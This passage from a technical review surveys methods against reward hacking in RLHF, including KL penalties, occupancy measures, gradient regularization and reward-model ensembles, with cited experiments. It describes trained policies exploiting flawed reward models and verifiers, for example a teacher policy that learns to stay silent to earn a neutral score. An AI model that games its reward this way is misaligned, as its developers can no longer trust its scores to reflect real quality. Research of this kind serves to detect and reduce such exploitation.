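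The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow, which might allow true value to rise. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or steers it toward a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' automatic controller did. A policy could vary the quality of its normal replies, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. With the divergence fixed, more extreme exploits require either fewer exploits or lower-quality normal replies. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, lowering quality loses less reward than exploiting less often, so quality drifts back toward the reference policy's level.

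The scores from the reward models they tested didn't seem to have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with Starling 7B-alpha and with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama would almost never produce it, since its log probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats and would raise the average score by about 0.026 points.

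Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and two reward models are a small sample. A designer can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but ordinary exploitation remains possible. The judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment could award at most 9 points, and the policies still exploited it. Heavy tails could explain a sudden failure at a tiny divergence, but they aren't needed to explain the failures researchers have measured so far.

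### Small changes that add up over many steps

A different problem with distance arises when a policy acts many times in a row. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which a policy gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step always acts much like the base policy, yet the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

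The usual KL penalty compares action distributions, meaning the probabilities of each action in a given situation. To capture the slow drift, Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures instead. The occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (average over runs of the sum of γᵗ over all times t at which the policy is in situation s and takes action a).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values of μ add up to one. Each value is roughly the share of time the policy is in a given situation and takes a given action. In the diabetes simulator, an occupancy penalty applies to the dangerous glucose levels the policy causes as well as to the doses it chooses.

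They compared the penalties in several simulated tasks, including glucose control, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, steering a few autonomous cars in traffic, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
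|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In glucose control, the KL penalty on actions prevented a disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Penalizing divergence in occupancy instead recovered most of the possible gain, judged against the −43.4 scored by a policy trained directly on the true reward. Replacing KL divergence with χ² added a little more. In traffic, the penalty on actions worked almost as well as the others. The tomato task was the only one where the choice of χ² mattered most. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward.

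The χ² divergence penalizes rare outputs more than KL divergence does because it averages the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a policy makes an output a million times more likely, each occurrence counts as a million in the χ² average but only 13.8 in the KL average.

In single-turn chat, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent. The prompt comes from a dataset and the episode ends after one action, the whole reply, so the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. The chat experiment could therefore compare only the two divergences. The χ² penalty scored 16.94 (standard deviation across seeds 0.07) and the KL penalty scored 16.81 (0.27), so χ² was more consistent but not clearly better. The choice between actions and occupancy matters when a model trains over several turns of conversation or with tools.

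Occupancy penalties are harder to apply, because there is no simple formula for the divergence between two occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the policy's behavior from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the divergence. This adds a second learned component to the training objective, which could have its own errors.

### Moving the reference policy

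Ackermann and colleagues found that moving the reference policy during training often improved the results, although it should make exploitation worse if a reward model's error grows with distance from the starting policy. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some runs they kept the reference policy fixed, and in others they reset it to the current policy at regular intervals, so that the penalty always measured distance from a recent version.

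With resets, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. It was almost unchanged for Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 82.0% against 82.5%. On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model but worse for the other two.

In theory, resets simply weaken the penalty. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r(y)/λ), up to a constant, so after i rounds the policy is the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty of λ/i. Four rounds at λ = 1 would therefore end at the optimum for λ = 0.25, the setting at which the exploit won in the earlier worked example. But when Ackermann and colleagues tried weaker fixed penalties on the 1-billion-parameter model, none matched the resets. Real training doesn't reach these optima exactly,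 so the benefit must have come from the path that training took.

They also measured the reward model's loss on pairs of outputs from the current policy, using the gold model's preferences as the correct labels. Within each round, the loss fell once the reward had leveled off. The next round began with a reward model that was more accurate on the policy's outputs, although the reward model hadn't changed. This is direct evidence against the premise that error always grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

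Ackermann and colleagues propose instead that exploits tend to be sharp maxima of the reward, where a small change in the output or in the policy's parameters greatly lowers the score. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer full marks because of one odd piece of formatting, and low marks without it. At a flat maximum, similar outputs get similar scores.

Their argument for why sharpness indicates error rests on the assumption that true quality changes gradually. If two nearly identical replies can't differ much in quality, a reward model that gives them very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. Let g be the largest true difference in reward between such replies, and let P be the probability that two replies from the policy are nearly identical but the reward model scores them more than K points apart. If K exceeds g, the reward model's average loss exceeds that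 of the true reward by at least

2P · (σ(K) − σ(g))²,

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. For instance, with P = 0.1, K = 3 and g = 0.5, the excess is at least 0.02. The other half of the argument is that a flat maximum in the policy's parameters makes such pairs rare.

Gradient regularization favors flat maxima directly. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which describes how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change. This keeps the policy away from steep regions without requiring it to stay near a reference policy. In one experiment, the extra calculation lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the outputs.

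Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. On GSM8K with the language-model judge, the larger policy reached 67.8% accuracy with gradient regularization and 55.5% with the KL penalty, while the smaller policy reached 41.0% and 24.2%, respectively. In an unregularized run, the length of the gradient increased as exploitation began, which fits the diagnosis.

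The theory has gaps, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while language models choose discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of how similar two replies are, but true quality may not change gradually with similarity, since one changed digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. A reward model can also have maxima that are flat and still wrong, and gradient regularization could steer the policy toward them. Ackermann and colleagues didn't observe this, but a systematic bias toward longer answers or copied sentences seems more likely to produce a broad region of inflated scores than a narrow peak. Sharpness is therefore a plausible explanation for odd formatting tricks, but less so for errors that a reward model learns from its raters.

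### When the reference policy is a poor guide

The KL penalty also assumes that the reference policy's own behavior is acceptable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this assumption can fail even if the reference policy imitates people who never misbehave. When an imitator has seen too little to know what those people would do in a new situation, it has to spread its probability over many actions, including some they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common.

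A policy can have a low KL divergence from the imitator and still have a high one from the people the imitator was trained to copy. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained policy copies the imitator exactly. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

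Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a rival that makes identical predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts behavior that maximizes reward. If the rival's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that starts maximizing reward after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More demonstrations raise this figure extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

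Cohen and colleagues looked for something similar in a real language model. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. It either failed to restrain the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy or prevented it from learning at all. They therefore built a strict limit on KL divergence into the policy, set at either 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

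With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them, so the policy could continue the pattern while adding almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time.

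In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL divergence, the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent, which suggests that the policy was further from human behavior than from Mixtral. The experiment supports their account of how a policy amplifies simple behavior that an imitator fails to rule out. They note that it doesn't confirm the theorem's further premise, that strategies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple.

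Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If one of those hypotheses is true, limiting the policy's divergence from this imitator also limits its divergence from the people being imitated. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the policy asks for human help. They knew of no practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

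A reference policy can also have too little variance in new situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in simulated robot tasks in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their reference policies were neural networks trained on expert demonstrations, and the variance of their actions fell almost to zero in situations far from those demonstrations. For normally distributed actions, the KL penalty on a given deviation is inversely proportional to the reference policy's variance, so a standard deviation ten times too small makes the penalty a hundred times larger. The penalty then pulled the policy strongly toward actions for which the demonstrations provided little evidence. Using a reference policy whose variance grew away from the demonstrations solved the problem and greatly improved performance.

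The reference policy's mistakes matter even in familiar situations if the reward accepts them. When the reward is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for all others, the formula for the penalized optimum multiplies every accepted answer's probability by the same factor, exp(1/λ). The policy therefore keeps the base model's ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted. If the base model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 10% of the time, a quarter of the policy's accepted answers are wrong at every strength of the penalty.

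Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether real training keeps this mix. They trained a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. In one condition, the verifier accepted each planted answer on only one problem and rejected it on the other 63. Because the problems shared parameters, those rejections made the planted answer less likely on every problem. Training without a KL penalty reduced the planted answers' share of accepted answers from about 13% to 2.5%. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 canceled this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

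When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, no rejections corrected it, and at a higher learning rate its share rose by 60 percentage points. Keeping the base model's mix of answers would have been much better. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. Their model is tiny and they planted the errors themselves, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

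Tuning the penalty cannot solve this problem in general. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check decides whether an answer earns reward. They prove that no method relying only on the policy and the verifier's decisions can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with the correct answers in one being the accepted errors in the other. Training would produce the same record in both, so an update that reduces errors in one world would reduce correct answers in the other. A KL penalty uses no information beyond that record. It may still help in particular cases, but a guarantee requires further evidence about correctness, which Moya and colleagues obtain by auditing some accepted answers.

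### Training without the penalty

Several recent training recipes leave out the KL penalty when rewards come from rules, such as checking a final answer against the known solution. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and say that Kimi kept the penalty for stability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two others. Hu and colleagues scaled up PPO on reasoning tasks without a KL term, and Yu and colleagues removed the term from GRPO because better reasoning can require a policy very different from the initial model.

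The assumption that a reward is reliable only near the reference policy gives little reason to keep the KL penalty when the reward comes from a rule. A learned reward model has to extrapolate when the policy produces unfamiliar outputs, but a rule applies the same test to every output. The test can still be wrong, as when a program passes the available tests and fails on other inputs, but this error doesn't necessarily get worse as the policy moves away from the reference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without repairing it.

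A small penalty can still help prevent the collapse that the Bayesian account warns of. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy approaches the base model's distribution restricted to accepted answers as the penalty shrinks toward zero. That policy preserves the variety of the base model's accepted answers, including any wrong answers the verifier accepts.

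The risk of dropping the KL penalty depends on the source of the reward. In Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, when a rule checked the answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 72.9% accuracy without the penalty and 72.4% with it. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 52.1% without it and 44.2% with it. When a language model judged the answers instead, dropping the penalty lowered the larger policy's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

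## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties treat disagreement as measurement error

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model is wrong about the new outputs. An ensemble is an attempt to find out where the reward model is wrong. There are four common ways to combine the scores of its member models into one reward:

- The mean of the members' scores.
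- The median, or middle score.
- The minimum, or lowest score.
- The mean minus c times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and c sets the cost of disagreement.

Suppose five members score an honest reply and an exploit that fools only one of them. With c = 0.5, the rules give these rewards:

| Reply | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance penalty |
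|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploit | 4.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.13 |

The two replies have the same mean score. If the policy found a version of the exploit that the fooled member scored 9, its mean would be a full point higher than the other reply's. Averaging assumes that members' errors are independent and cancel, but training pushes the policy toward outputs on which they don't. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest score is, so it fails only when an exploit fools three of the five members.

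Taking the ensemble's minimum score works if at least one member doesn't overrate the output. But it also penalizes harmless disagreement, because one member that underrates a good reply can drag its score down. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

Both the minimum and the variance penalty assume that disagreement is a sign of uncertainty and that uncertainty should lower the reward. Neither method distinguishes a lone high score that is mistaken from one that is correct. If the first member had been the only one to score an excellent reply correctly, the scores, and therefore the deduction, could have been the same.

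These rules also need scores on a common scale. Since training fits only differences between scores, one member could score every reply ten points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that member's score, and the other four would have no effect. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, calls keeping scores centered near zero during training crucial and often overlooked by practitioners.

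### Noise in the labels and lack of data

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. If 100 people compare two replies and split evenly, a good reward model should predict even odds, and more comparisons won't change that. If nobody has compared replies of this kind, the model may also predict even odds, but more data could change the prediction a lot. Statisticians call uncertainty from noisy labels aleatoric and uncertainty from missing data epistemic.

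An ensemble can help to separate them. Let each member predict a probability p that one reply beats another. The variance of the label, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is then

(variance of p across members) + (average of p(1 − p) across members).

If every ensemble member predicts a probability of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, all of it from label noise. The total is still 0.25 if half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, but 0.16 of it then comes from disagreement between members, which more data should reduce.

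In practice the separation is less clear. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that flipping a quarter of the labels made ensemble members disagree much more from the start, even though they all trained on the same labels. Noisy labels probably constrain the scores less, so the random seed affects them more.

### The premises of the measurement-error diagnosis

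As a complete remedy for exploitation, an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement rests on three premises:

- The members' errors are independent enough that they rarely all overrate the same output.
- The members disagree wherever they are wrong.
- Their disagreement reflects error, and not a real difference in what people want.

Independence between members' errors matters most for the mean. If each error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of K members has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). With five members, the variance falls to 0.2σ² if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.6σ² if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more members can never reduce it below 0.5σ². The minimum and the variance penalty depend on independence too, because an error that all members share does not affect their spread.

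*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes the second premise, that some function of the estimated uncertainty bounds the reward error. Its method measures disagreement between networks separately from variation between human annotations, and lowers actions' scores based on both. The assumption is much stronger than a correlation between uncertainty and error. To exploit the reward, a policy needs only one kind of output with a large error and little disagreement, and training searches for such outputs.

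### When raters disagree for good reasons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what reward models learn from people who want different things. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. Random mistakes also count as hidden context, but they are fairly harmless. If their effects average to zero and are independent and identically distributed across outputs, a reward model trained on unlimited data will, under mild conditions, rank outputs by their average value to raters.

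With other kinds of hidden context, the reward model can rank outputs quite differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. The score reflects how often people prefer an output but not how much it matters to them.

Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points on average, but only 20% of users prefer a reply that mentions it, so the reward model learns to prefer replies that leave it out.

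With enough data, every member of an ensemble trained on all these comparisons would learn the same 20% and give the same low score, so the ensemble wouldn't reveal the problem. A model that predicted the whole distribution of users' values would show a wide spread, but penalizing that spread could make the problem worse. If the reward were the value to the least satisfied 1% of users, mentioning the grant would score −1 and leaving it out would score 0.

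Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict such distributions. They stress that the predicted spread represents hidden context rather than limited data, so it can remain even with infinitely many comparisons. They trained the models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on only the helpfulness data, the text of the conversation accounted for 89% of the variance in scores. The figure was 77% with only the harmlessness data and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model detected the difference in criteria, although the training data didn't identify which criterion applied to each comparison.

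Penalizing this spread helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of such prompts. A distributional model that divided scores into categories did so for 32.1% using its mean score, but only 13.4% using the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. A version that assumed normal distributions improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and its helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points.

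The penalty worked here because it lowered the scores of replies that did well on one criterion and badly on the other. That makes sense for harmful requests, but the same rule would suppress information about the Pell Grant. More accurate measurement can't settle whether to penalize this kind of disagreement, because that depends on whose objections should count.

Comparisons alone also can't show how large the spread is. In a model where each output's value has a normal distribution, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two more labels per output fix the scale, one for whether its value exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, an output that passes them 84% and 50%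 of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes them 69% and 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In their experiments, other reward models or language-model judges supplied the threshold labels, so the labels could carry those models' errors.

It is still unclear how much human disagreement is noise. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF and argues that judgments of a reply often form several clusters. A single average with random scatter would describe such judgments badly. But individual people also judge inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that most annotators in a dataset of harm judgments varied less than a random baseline, and that consistency differed by degree, with no separate group of bad annotators.

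Many datasets can't show why annotators disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that when three people label an item and split two to one, the dissenter may have a different standard or may have misread the text. Having more annotators per item would help, as would publishing each person's labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, at first included only the average of five annotators' scores, and the individual scores were added later.

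### The first controlled test

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labeled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

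In one condition, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. A single gold model had supplied the original labels, so none of this disagreement could reflect a real difference in values. The third premise therefore held by design, and the experiment tested only the other two.

In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxy raised the final gold reward above the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance prevented overoptimization in both conditions. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

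Averaging the five reward models' scores failed to prevent exploitation, which counts against the idea that exploitation comes only from errors that cancel across models. This evidence isn't decisive, because averaging only five models leaves some of their individual errors in place. The models were also trained on the same flipped labels, so averaging could remove only the differences that came from their random seeds.

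Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With a KL weight of just 0.01, both prevented it without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The ensemble therefore allowed a much smaller KL penalty but didn't remove the need for one.

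The researchers also tracked disagreement during PPO training, which gives more direct evidence for the diagnosis. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean reward, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with c = 0.1. As the diagnosis predicts, policies trained on the mean were moving toward outputs on which the members disagreed.

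Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and the gains persisted with larger proxy reward models and more data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring layers on one shared network achieved about the same gold reward as three separate reward models while using less compute.

A more recent test of the variance penalty had mixed results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones of similar total size. On Reddit summaries, the ensemble did worse for all four policies. Pythia 1B trained with the ensemble won 6.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 21.0% when trained with the single model and 15.7% before reinforcement learning. On AlpacaFarm, the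 ensemble did better for both policies, with win rates of 38.3% against 26.9% and 46.9% against 42.3%. The small size of the ensemble's members may explain some of the worse results, but larger members didn't improve the Pythia 1B result.

### What the combination rules assume, in theory

Researchers used ensembles for several years before much theory justified them. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging works if each member is an independent draw from the same distribution of possible reward models, all scores are bounded, and the average over that distribution equals the true reward for every output. The true reward of the optimal policy for the mean of n members then approaches that of the best KL-penalized policy at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of members halves the bound on the shortfall.

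The proof first bounds the shortfall by a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the typical error of the averaged score, both measured on the reference policy's outputs. It then uses the fact that averaging n independent errors with mean zero divides the typical error by √n. The constant depends on the KL weight λ, because the same scoring error distorts the optimal policy more when the penalty is weak.

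The theorem requires A to equal V, so in the earlier split of the gap between score and intended value, only S − A is left to remove. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. Their theorem shows that averaging is sufficient if the measurement-error diagnosis is correct, but it is not evidence for that diagnosis.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the distribution of an output's possible scores worse, but must pay for each nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. If the price per nat is λ, the same as the weight of the KL penalty, the worst-case reward is

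−λ log(average of e^(−r/λ) over the members' scores r).

This approaches the mean as λ grows and the minimum as λ shrinks toward zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2λ) times the variance, which is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2λ).

In the five-member example at λ = 1, the formula gives the honest reply 0.99 and the exploit 0.46. The variance penalty gives the exploit −0.13, which is lower than any member's score, because one extreme score among four low ones is far from a normal distribution. At λ = 0.1, the formula gives the exploit 0.22, while the variance penalty gives it −10.3. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in an ensemble whose members split into two groups.

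The formula also implies a much heavier penalty than researchers have used. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, it would set c at 50, whereas they used 0.1 when measuring disagreement during PPO. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty weight equal to the KL weight only for simplicity, and suggest tuning c separately may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. For normally distributed scores, an estimate from five models has a typical relative error of about 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take 201 models.

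The same paper shows that uncertainty doesn't by itself justify a lower reward. If we treat the reward as evidence, as in the Bayesian account of the KL penalty, averaging over the uncertainty gives λ log(average of e^(r/λ)), which is never lower than the mean reward. At λ = 1 the exploit would score 2.48 and the honest reply 1.01. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic formula because they want to limit reward hacking. An engineer who penalizes disagreement likewise decides that rewarding a bad output is worse than missing a good one.

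### Checking the uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty penalty can only work as well as the uncertainty estimate it uses. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate uncertainty: training several small scoring networks on top of one language model, lightly fine-tuning several versions of a language model, randomly removing parts of a network, and applying a Bayesian calculation to the final scoring layer. It trains them on three preference datasets and tests them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

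No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for methods that leave the language model unchanged. These methods did much better with a reward model already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs than with a general-purpose model. This suggests that many earlier ensembles started from a poorly chosen model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

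Calibration was fairly good. A reward model is calibrated if the replies it gives an 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time. In the two model sizes examined in detail, predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the upper and lower bounds were off by less than one point. But the error for the bounds counts only results that fall outside them, so very wide bounds would also score well.

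*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the effects of training. Its calibration results therefore apply to a fixed set of replies, none of which came from a policy trained against the reward models. A reward model that is well calibrated on those replies could still be confidently wrong about the unusual outputs that a policy finds during training.

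## Where ensembles have failed

An ensemble can reduce only the errors that its members don't share. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives the average error a variance of 0.68σ² with five members and 0.604σ² with a hundred. Two members with independent errors would reduce it to 0.5σ².

Penalizing disagreement doesn't correct errors that ensemble members share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) split each member's error into a shared part c and an individual part u, which are independent of each other. The average error of m members then has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/m, while the expected variance of the members' scores around their mean is Var(u) · (m − 1)/m. The second expression doesn't include c, so the penalty responds only to individual errors, which averaging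 already reduces.

For example, the honest reply in the earlier table has scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8. If an exploit of the same true quality gains three extra points from every member, its mean and median are 4.0, its minimum is 3.8, and its score under the variance penalty is 3.99. Each rule overrates the exploit by three points.

### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human-labeled data to study how much error real reward models share. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

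The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with their articles. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human comparisons, and those for the third were trained on labeled examples of whether one text follows from another.

The 25 reward models for each task were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on assistant replies and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

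Reward models' scores diverged when one of the models selected the outputs. The researchers drew 64 summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one that a given 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. That model's average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About 11% of the apparent gain disappeared with a new fine-tuning seed, and another 13% with new pretraining. The remaining three quarters may not all have been real improvement, because all the models were trained on the same comparisons.

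Ensembles of five reward models did improve the results. The researchers used a larger reward model to compare the selected Reddit summaries with summaries from the policy before optimization. Summaries selected using a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Those selected using an ensemble's mean score won 87.3% of the time if the members differed only in fine-tuning and 90.0% if they differed in pretraining.

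Penalizing disagreement between reward models improved little on averaging their scores. For the ensemble with different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. These cautious rules did slightly better than averaging only with smaller reward models. This result fits poorly with the measurement-error diagnosis, under which disagreement should show where the errors are. Coste and colleagues had found a clear advantage for cautious rules, but in an experiment where they had added the label noise themselves.

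Reinforcement learning put more optimization pressure on the ensembles. The table shows the average score the larger reward model gave to policies trained on the assistant task with the smallest reward models. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
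| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the KL penalty weakened, overoptimization appeared first with the single reward model, then with the ensemble whose members shared pretraining. It appeared last with the ensemble whose members had different pretraining, but that ensemble's score also fell at the weakest penalty.

With 3-billion-parameter members, the ensembles' scores kept rising even at a weight of 0.01. But the larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the members and could share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons. PaLM 2 still rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings also showed more exploitation, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

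### Exploits that every member rewarded

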